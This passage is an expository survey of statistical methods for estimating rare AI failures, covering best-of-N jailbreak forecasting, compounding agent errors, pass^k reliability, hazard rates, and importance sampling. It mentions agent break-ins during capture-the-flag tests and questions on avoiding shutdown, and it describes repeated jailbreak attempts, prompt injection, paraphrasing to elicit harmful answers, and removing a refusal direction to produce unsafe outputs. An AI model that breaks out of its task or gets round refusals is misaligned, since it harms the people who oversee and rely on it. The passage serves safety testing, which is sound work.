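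In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to safety testing and called their method SABER. They tested three attack methods on two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and had two AI judges label the results, which gave 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, then tried to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from a sample of 100 per request. An attempt can include rewording the request, so p covers variation in the prompt as well as in the output.

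The version of SABER that worked best starts from the measured rate at n attempts and uses the beta distribution only to extend it:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵃ

For model C, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts gives 1 − 0.783 × 0.1⁰·¹, or 38 percent, close to the true 37.

On the real data, SABER's predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method, an 86.2 percent reduction in error. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 points and 89.6 percent, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66, which agrees with the abstract. SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5 percent and the measured rate was 88.6 percent. It overestimated the risk in two of the 12 combinations and underestimated it in nine, and underestimating is the more dangerous error for a safety forecast.

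The simpler method estimated each prompt's p as its observed failure rate in 100 outputs, then applied 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ to each prompt separately. It never overestimated the risk. A prompt with a p of 0.5 percent has a 61 percent chance of showing no failures in 100 outputs, in which case the method treats it as completely safe, although it would almost certainly fail within 1,000. The cause is again convexity, but here random errors in the estimates of p lead the method to understate the risk. Averaging p over prompts before applying the formula overstates it.

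The fitted distributions also explain why the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. A larger a means that the success rate grows faster in the long run, although one passage in the paper states this backwards. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with one of the judges, one attack method succeeded more often than another on a single attempt but had fallen behind by 15 attempts. According to the fits, the first method had an average success rate of about 27 percent and an a of 0.16, while the second had an average of about 15 percent and an a of 0.37. At 1,000 attempts their measured success rates were 75 and 93 percent, so a developer who compared them on one attempt would have misjudged which was the greater threat over many attempts.

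Feng and colleagues also estimated how many attempts it would take to succeed on 95 percent of requests. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Much of this efficiency comes from the beta assumption. In a simulation limited to 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got their most precise estimate of the parameter a from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Without the assumption, ten attempts per request would be enough to estimate only ten moments of p, and a forecast for 1,000 attempts could be far off no matter how many requests the test contained.

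### When the beta assumption fails

Combustion engineers make the same kind of assumption when they presume a beta distribution for the mixture fraction. *Exploring the beta-pdf in variable-density turbulent mixing* (2010) calls this distribution a convenient choice. In both fields, the assumption keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 100 percent but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

The engineers have better grounds for choosing the beta distribution. *A General Probabilistic Approach for Quantitative Assessment of LES Combustion Models* (2017) compared it with measurements from a flame and found it adequate for the mixture fraction. *The role of presumed probability density function* (2013) points out that it is less suitable for quantities that chemical reactions change, because their distributions often have several peaks. No comparable physical process is known to give p a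 beta distribution. Feng and colleagues call the choice natural because it is mathematically convenient to combine with counts of successes and failures.

Their own check was moderately encouraging. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations, and the largest prediction error, 6 points, occurred in one of the other three. But with only 159 requests, such a test can easily miss a poor fit in the part of the distribution that matters most for long forecasts.

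One likely departure from the beta distribution is a group of prompts that never fail, since the distribution predicts that every prompt will fail eventually. About 52 percent of model C's prompts have a p below one in 10,000. If all of those prompts had a p of exactly zero, the share of prompts that fail within 100 attempts would drop by only 0.05 percentage points, but the share that fail within a million attempts would be 48 percent instead of 69. A test with 100 outputs per prompt would have little chance of distinguishing the two distributions. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of unbreakable prompts, but that share is hard to estimate from a small number of attempts for the same reason.

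A few unusually resistant prompts can also distort the fit. Singh and Singh found an example in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 3 70B solved one of the 127 problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, but solved every other problem more than 20 percent of the time. A beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts per problem predicted that 0.001 percent of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The more direct estimate was about 0.2 percent, and even the bottom of its uncertainty range was more than 85 times the prediction. On the three other datasets they studied, the beta forecast overestimated the share of unsolved problems by 6 to 43 percent of the central estimate. In an attack test, these errors would overstate risk in the GSM8K case and understate it in the others.

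Judges' mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe output in a thousand, model C's measured failure rate at 1,000 attempts would be 77 percent instead of 37 percent. Feng and colleagues' measured rates have the same weakness because they also depend on AI judges. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6 percent with one judge and 88.0 percent with the other.

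The values of a and b are also specific to the prompts, model, attack method and judge used, and changing any of these may require a new fit. The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that the attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes attackers who revise their approach after each refusal, and these attackers' success could rise faster than the forecast. If a company blocks accounts after repeated suspicious requests, success would rise more slowly than the forecast, because many later attempts would never take place.

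## Multi-step runs, where each output becomes an input

Separate attempts at a prompt can be independent because each starts from the same text, but the steps within a single attempt usually aren't. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by calling software tools and reading the results. It adds each output to its context, the text it receives before producing the next one, so one unlucky output can change the probabilities of everything that follows.

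Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, write the probability of a run as a chain. If h₀ is the state at the start and hₜ is the state after t steps, including the user's request and everything the agent has seen and done, then

probability of a run = P(h₀) × P(step 1 | h₀) × P(step 2 | h₁) × P(step 3 | h₂) × …

where the vertical bar means "given". The rule that turns each state into probabilities for the next is the nearest thing in AI systems to an equation of motion. In the equation dx/dt = −x², the exact value of x determines what happens next, but the mean of many copies does not. An agent's full context likewise determines the probabilities of its next output, but the share of runs that contain a mistake does not, because the effect of a mistake depends on what it was.

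*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) demonstrated this feedback with the small open model Qwen3 8B. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and began each line with the number of records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one line of the model's own history, about 100 records into each run, to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number. When every later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

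### Why step averages are not enough

Let X₁ be 1 if the first step of a run is correct and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the other steps. The chance of a clean run, meaning one with no errors, is the mean of the product of all these values. For two steps,

⟨X₁X₂⟩ = ⟨X₁⟩⟨X₂⟩ + ⟨X₁′X₂′⟩

where a prime marks the difference from the mean. The same algebra produces the Reynolds stresses. The last term is zero if the steps are independent, and only then does multiplying the two averages give the right answer.

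Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, 0.95¹⁰ or about 60 percent of runs have no errors. If all the errors fall in the same runs, 95 percent have none. If no run ever contains more than one error, only 50 percent have none. The step averages are identical in all three cases. They leave out a correlation term for every group of two or more steps, which makes 1,013 terms for a ten-step task.

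A tester can avoid these terms by measuring the hazard at each step, which is the probability that a run with no errors so far goes wrong at that step. One minus the hazard is the chance that the step is right given that all the earlier ones were, and the product of these chances over all steps is exactly the chance of a clean run. An ordinary step average differs because it also includes runs that have already gone wrong.

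The difference is large when one error leads to others. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent at every step, and every step after the first error is also wrong. The chance of a clean ten-step run is still 60 percent, since later errors can't affect it. But average accuracy drops from 95 percent at the first step to 60 percent at the tenth, and multiplying the ten averages would give a clean-run rate of only 6 percent. The mean number of errors per run is 2.4, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent. So compounding of this kind makes bad runs worse without making them more common. How much that matters depends on whether the harm grows with each error.

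### Do errors compound?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no errors. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

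To find out why, the researchers edited the models' histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at that point, so context length was not their main problem. Larger models were no less affected by their own errors than smaller ones. However, versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in current agents, although keeping a running total is much simpler than most of what agents do.

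Sinha and colleagues also show how long a run could be if errors were independent and an agent never corrected them. With a per-step accuracy p, the number of steps that an agent completes with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An accuracy of 99 percent per step gives an even chance of completing 69 steps, and 99.9 percent gives 693. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn at least 80 percent of the time, which would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

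In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on tasks of different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with task length, as it would with a constant hazard. Average step accuracy also fell, from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But this average would fall even with a constant hazard, because agents rarely recovered from an error and the later averages include runs that had already failed.

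The same study reports a mean step reliability of 61 percent and projects that 42 percent of eight-step tasks would succeed, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2 percent. The gap is probably because the projection averages over combinations with very different reliabilities, and the average of the eighth powers can be far larger than the eighth power of the average.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success fell faster than geometrically with length in 23,392 runs with ten models. It attributes this to positive correlation between errors, but if the average error rate at each step is held fixed, positive correlation makes error-free runs more common. A better explanation is that the risk of an error at each step rises with length.

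### Success on every attempt

Someone who relies on an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same kind of case correctly every time. *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The benchmark determines success by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, so no judge has to interpret the agent's answers (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). When *τ-bench* was published, GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only about 25 percent of those tasks.

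If p is the chance of success on one attempt at a task, pass^k is ⟨pᵏ⟩, the kth moment of p across tasks. If anything short of success counts as a failure, one minus pass^k is the rate of at least one failure in k attempts. Testers can estimate pass^k like any other moment. It is never below the kth power of the mean success rate, and the two are equal only if every task has the same p. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, treat the gap as a sign of hidden variation.

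Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran current models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim:

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about 0.03 percent of them. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed almost equally often on single attempts, but their rates of succeeding 20 times in a row are far apart. The standard errors that Li and colleagues report imply that differences between tasks account for about 86 percent of the variance in GPT-6 Astra's results and 50 percent in Kimi-K3's. GPT-6 Astra therefore tends to succeed every time on a task or fail every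 time. A company could find the tasks GPT-6 Astra can't do and give them to somebody else, whereas one success by Kimi-K3 is weak evidence that its next attempt will succeed.

Some failures are also consistent across models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analytical work in several stages, reports that in one category of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and that the failures recurred when agents tried the same tasks again.

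None of these figures separates harmless failures from harmful ones. Li and colleagues classified the failed runs and found that the final problem was a wrong change to the records in 2.0 percent of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3 percent of GPT-5.4's. The two models succeed on one attempt at similar rates, 66.5 and 65.4 percent, but by this count GPT-5.4 made such changes about four times as often.

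### Hazard rates and the length of tasks

Real tasks seldom divide neatly into steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons for 80 percent success were four to six times shorter, and the dataset was too small to estimate horizons for 95 percent success with confidence.

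Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, so doubling the length would square the chance of success. The half-life is the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Under this assumption, the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured 80 and 50 percent horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

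In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing the data fitted with a Weibull curve:

chance of success = exp[−(t/s)^γ]

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the timescale, and γ determines whether the hazard is constant (γ = 1), falls (γ < 1) or rises (γ > 1). The fitted values of γ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. But the curve that Kwa and colleagues used fits about equally well, and its 99 percent horizons are 20 times longer than the Weibull ones. Both curves match the data in the middle, where most of it is, but differ in the tail.

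A curve of this kind can fall even if the hazard stays constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a hazard of 1 percent per step, and half are hard, with a hazard of 20 percent. The combined hazard starts at 10.5 percent and drops to 3 percent by the eleventh step, because by then few of the surviving runs are on hard tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like the fitted ones are compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, however precisely the curves are measured.

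Zhao's remedy is to run each task twice. With a constant hazard, two successes on a 30-minute task are as likely as one success on a 60-minute task of the same difficulty per minute, since both require 60 minutes without a failure. This holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks if long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones. If the hazard rises as a task goes on, two short successes are more likely than one long one. The second moment, pass^2, therefore provides information missing from the mean success rate.

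Zhao applied the method to tens of thousands of runs published by METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon study, and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the results suggested a rising one. Results from the newer dataset were less clear. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could test the same way showed a rising hazard. But in an analysis of all pairs of runs, none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for humans. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to decide between these explanations.

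### Tail risk across a workflow

Pan and colleagues tried to control the tail while a run is in progress. Their system, TAS, drafts several outputs for each step and gives each draft a cost according to how dangerous it looks, using fixed rules and a language model. It then calculates a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of the highest costs:

M = ∫ σ(u) F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from α to 1

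F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of outcomes do not exceed. The tail begins at the cutoff α, which the researchers recommend setting to about 0.95. The weight σ(u) increases with u, so the worst outcomes count most. With equal weights, M would be the conditional value at risk. With a cutoff of 0.95 and fewer than 20 drafts, M is the cost of the worst draft.

TAS sets a risk budget for the whole run and subtracts the risk of each earlier step, so a risky early step leaves less room for risk later. It then compares M with what remains. If M is too high, TAS discards the step and has the agent try another. After several rejections, it ends the run with a safe response.

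The researchers tested TAS on six models, the most recent being GPT-5.2, and their main results cover four. On average across those four, attackers who put malicious instructions in the user's request succeeded 77 percent of the time without a defence, 64 percent with the best competing defence and 45 percent with TAS. When the instructions were hidden in material the agent reads, the figures were 49, 46 and 30 percent. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

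Replacing the tail measure with a plain average of the costs raised the attackers' success rates to 79 and 47 percent, about the same as with no defence. Part of this difference may reflect strictness, because an average is never higher than the tail measure and so lets more steps through on the same budget. The complete system still allowed nearly half of the attacks in user requests to succeed, but a version that ignored how earlier steps affect later ones allowed 57 percent, which suggests that the dependence between steps matters too.

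### Testing whole runs

A tester who runs complete tasks and scores only the final result doesn't need to estimate correlations, because they are already present in every run. Following each copy of a system separately and averaging at the end avoids the closure problem in the same way. Scoring complete runs gives a direct estimate of the success rate for the tasks, lengths and conditions tested. The final check must still cover whatever could go wrong. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a check of whether the model had captured the flag would have missed the break-ins.

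The main drawback is expense, because a ten-step run provides ten observations of steps but only one of a whole run. Li and colleagues needed 10,140 runs per model, and the standard error for Claude Opus 5 was still 1.9 percentage points, mostly because the tasks differed so much. Mittal ran out of budget before completing the longest agent tests. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the single-attempt success rate, too often from a single run of the benchmark, which can't give pass^k for any k above 1.

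Tran-Truong and Le offer a method that needs fewer runs and works much like a closure model. Their program sorts the steps of recorded runs into a few categories, such as planning or reading a tool's result, and estimates how often each category leads to each of the others, to success or to failure. It can then predict the success rate for a different number of steps without new runs. The method adds the assumption that the next step depends only on the current category. Serval's experiment shows how this can fail, since a single wrong number in the history changed every later count while the kind of step stayed the same. The program includes statistical checks for such problems, and in seven controlled tests its predictions were within 5.3 percentage points of the held-out results. Tran-Truong and Le have not yet validated it on full recordings from τ-bench.

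## Rare failures that the test sample does not contain

A tester who scores complete runs captures every dependence between their steps, but learns nothing directly about a failure that none of the runs contained. Averaging, by contrast, can hide failures that did occur. The break-ins Anthropic found hardly changed the average score, but they were in the transcripts when it looked. If a failure never occurs during a test, reporting the variance, the higher moments or every individual score would not help, because all the scores are the same.

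### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that every output has the same chance p of being a failure and that the outputs are independent. The chance that n outputs contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, a tester can set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

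p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a test of n outputs contains no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would contain no failures. After 1,000 clean outputs the bound is 0.3 percent, and a model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate could also be zero, because the rule gives a limit and not an estimate.

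Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes 3 million outputs with no failures, and lowering it to one in a billion takes 3 billion. For comparison, OpenAI's deployment simulation was not meant for behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The limit is also too low if the test doesn't meet the rule's conditions. If the judge misses half of all failures, the correct limit doubles to 6/n. If the 1,000 outputs are ten responses to each of 100 prompts, the tester has sampled only 100 prompts. A model like B, which always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest, could then fail on 3 percent of prompts, or 30,000 times in a million uses, and still have a 5 percent chance of passing. And if users send prompts unlike those in the test, the test can't provide a limit, however many clean outputs it has.

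### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A harmless output is recorded as a zero whether the prompt's p is one in ten or one in a billion. The value of p would be much more informative, since a p of 1 percent is a warning even if every output so far was harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the highest values of p in a small test to predict how high p will go in a much larger set of prompts. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence for each topic and multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to the sentence's tokens. This gives the exact chance of that sentence, however small, without sampling any outputs.

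They then convert each p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −1.93 when it is one in a thousand, 0.37 when it is one half and 4.60 when it is 99 percent. The score can take any value, so extrapolating it never gives a probability above 1.

Next, they assume that the tail of the scores follows a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share of prompts with a score above s) = a × s + b

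They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest test scores. To predict the highest score among n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, which gives s = −(ln n + b)/a, and then convert s back into a probability.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has p above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has p above 0.01. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts divided −ln p by 1.5. A straight line implies that every further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again. The predicted highest p is then about 5 percent among 10,000 prompts, 13 percent among 100,000 and 26 percent among a million.

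The justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families as the number of values grows. One of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail that is nearly straight on this plot. The theorem does not determine which family applies to p, but Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink during training. The straight line is therefore a plausible assumption that needs testing.

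They tested it with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, using their mean and standard deviation. They call this the log-normal method, because it makes −ln p log-normally distributed. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were as follows:

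| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method resembles the flame models that presume a distribution's shape and fit it using the mean and variance. Ordinary queries largely determine that fit, although the forecast depends on the few most dangerous ones. The method also errs in the worse direction, underestimating the highest p in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the straight line. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut the straight line's error for the highest p by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but cut the log-normal error by only 0.08.

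An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error in p itself was below 2 percentage points for both methods. In 72 percent of cases, the straight line came within a factor of ten of the true maximum.

A fixed sentence is a poor measure of danger, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 to 500 outputs per query and checking each for a key term. Forecasts of the highest p were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and they were right 75 percent of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

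They also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for uses such as sales or medical advice, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the highest p was 5 percentage points for the straight line and 12 for the log-normal method. But the errors were closer, at 14 and 18 points, on the questions where a forecast matters most, those on which no tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

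A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test. The forecasts covered sets at most a thousand times larger than the test, and the extra queries always came from the same source as the test queries, whereas real attackers change their queries when they see what works. The line also can't predict failures from a separate group of very dangerous prompts if the ten points include no prompts like them.

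### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Estimating p for even one prompt by counting failures can take a great many outputs. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. They first took one output per request at temperature 0, which is called greedy decoding, and then sampled 10,000 per request at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful output:

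| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A greedy output is not a random draw, so the rule of three does not apply to it, and generating the output again would show almost nothing new. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests with deterministic outputs systematically underestimate the risk of rare, dangerous outputs. The number of samples can also change which model appears safer. With few outputs per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but beyond about 1,000 outputs per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

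With so many outputs, the judge's false alarms could explain part of the increase, but Olmo's result limits how many there could be. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate above about one in 50,000 would have produced more flagged requests than Olmo had. At that rate, false alarms could account for at most 18 percentage points of the other models' results, if the judge was equally accurate on their outputs.

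The full experiment required more than 3 million judged outputs per model. Angell and colleagues wanted to get similar estimates with far fewer, so they used importance sampling. This means drawing outputs from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often, and then correcting for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the model under test produces output x, let Q(x) be the probability that the proposal does, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from k outputs of the proposal is

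p ≈ (1/k) × sum over the k outputs of [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

An output x appears in the proposal's sample with frequency Q(x). Multiplying that frequency by P(x)/Q(x) gives P(x), the output's frequency under the model being tested, so summing over all harmful outputs gives p.

For example, suppose exactly one of a model's possible outputs to a prompt is harmful. The model produces it with probability one in 10,000, and the proposal produces it half the time. Each harmful draw from the proposal counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 draws will be harmful, so the estimate will be close to 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000, with a typical error of 4.5 percent. Direct sampling would need about 5 million outputs to be that precise, and 500 direct samples would contain no failures 95 percent of the time.

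The formula is correct only if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the tested model can. Suppose there is a second harmful output, also with a probability of one in 10,000, that the proposal never produces. The estimate will then be half of the true value, and the sample will contain no sign of the error. A proposal that produces the second output once in 100,000 draws is hardly better. The estimate is then right on average, but a sample of 500 will miss that output 99.5 percent of the time. When the output does appear, it counts as 10, which makes the estimate about 100 times too high.

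To build the proposal, Angell and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a direction in that activity associated with refusing. They partly removed this direction while the model was writing, which makes refusals less likely without any training. Removing more of it produces harmful outputs more often but also makes the outputs less typical of the original model, so the corrections vary more and the estimate becomes noisier.

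They therefore kept the proposal close to the original in two ways. The software can draw each token from a blend of the steered and original probabilities, and it can switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. If the blend includes any share of the original, the proposal can produce everything the original can. But with an equal blend, a 20-token output could still be up to a million times less likely under the proposal than under the original. Switching back limits this gap, because P(x)/Q(x) stops changing once both models use the same probabilities. The researchers chose the settings with a search on a tenth of the requests.

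On the benchmark, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and could estimate a p of about one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, tested on 20 ordinary but leading questions each, with the greatest reduction in outputs where the behaviour was rarest. But the researchers could check it only against 10,000 direct samples per prompt, and they left out prompts whose samples contained no failures. Some of their estimates are far too low to check this way. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated p was 5 in a trillion. By the rule of three, confirming that p is no higher than that would take 600 billion outputs without a failure.

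Cheaper estimates made it possible to study how much the wording of a prompt matters. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without any attempt to trick the model. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated p for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28 percent with the most harmful paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, so the researchers also drew fresh outputs for 100 of the requests. The table gives the share with at least one harmful answer in 100 outputs:

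| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

A very precise p for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when somebody asks the same thing differently. To predict the risk from n new prompts, Angell and colleagues use the share F(t) of tested prompts whose p is no higher than a threshold t:

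chance that at least one new prompt has a p above t = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 percent of the paraphrases, and the predictions agreed well with the other 70 percent. But paraphrases of the same request could fall into both groups, which made this easier than predicting risk from new requests. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any threshold above the highest p in the test. The straight line that Jones and colleagues fit covers that range, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates as inputs to it.

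Their method requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so most outside testers could not use it on a commercial model. It also depends on the judge's accuracy. On average, its estimate matches the rate at which the judge would flag the tested model's outputs, so it includes false alarms and leaves out harmful outputs that the judge does not recognise. The experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The researchers describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but have not tested these extensions.

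Other researchers are trying different ways to get from common events to rare ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, 2026) describes a technique that generates rare outputs through many small random changes, and reports a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured how readable a story-writing model's text was, so they are not evidence about harmful behaviour. A post called *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* proposes blending a model with a modified version that fails often, measuring the failure rate where it is high, and extrapolating back to the original. The trend it relies on is, by its own account, only an observed pattern and might not hold elsewhere.

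### Calculating averages from a network's weights

A network's weights determine all of its outputs, including those that never appear in a test, so in principle it is possible to calculate the probability of a failure without observing one. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simple version of this problem. They drew random inputs to small language models and asked how often a particular token would be the most probable next token.

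One of their approaches was importance sampling, this time over inputs. Another used activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. It split each recorded activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 1,000 real activations into a million artificial ones. Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

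*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports weaknesses in both importance sampling and recombining activations when the probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that triggered them and estimated their probability as zero. Recombining activations tended to overestimate the probability because it treats the two parts being recombined as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

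Their own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give a total probability of one in a billion. At every stage, the program keeps the activations closest to triggering the token, copies them and changes the copies slightly at random. This removes the independence assumption, but the program must instead assume a formula for how activations are distributed, and the true distribution may differ.

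When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method was more accurate on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombining activations could do better, because its errors were usually overestimates. The best estimator therefore depends on whether a tester worries more about missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

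The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, has since developed a method called cumulant propagation that needs no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest form. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to each sum, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

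The program starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean and covariances of the numbers in each layer from those in the layer before. Weighted sums cause no difficulty. If a layer's inputs have the vector of means μ and the table of covariances Σ, and W is the table of weights, the sums have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ exactly. (The superscript T means that rows and columns change places.)

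The ReLU creates a closure problem. Suppose its input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applying the ReLU to the mean gives 0, but the mean output is higher because the ReLU keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to 0. If the input is normally distributed, the mean output is 1/√(2π) (about 0.40). If the input is −1 half the time and +1 the other half, the mean output is 0.50. If it is 0 in 99 percent of cases, and −10 or +10 in half a percent each, the mean output is only 0.05. All three inputs have the same mean and variance, so those two moments do not determine the mean output.

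The simplest useful version of the program assumes a normal distribution. For an input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it calculates

mean output = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

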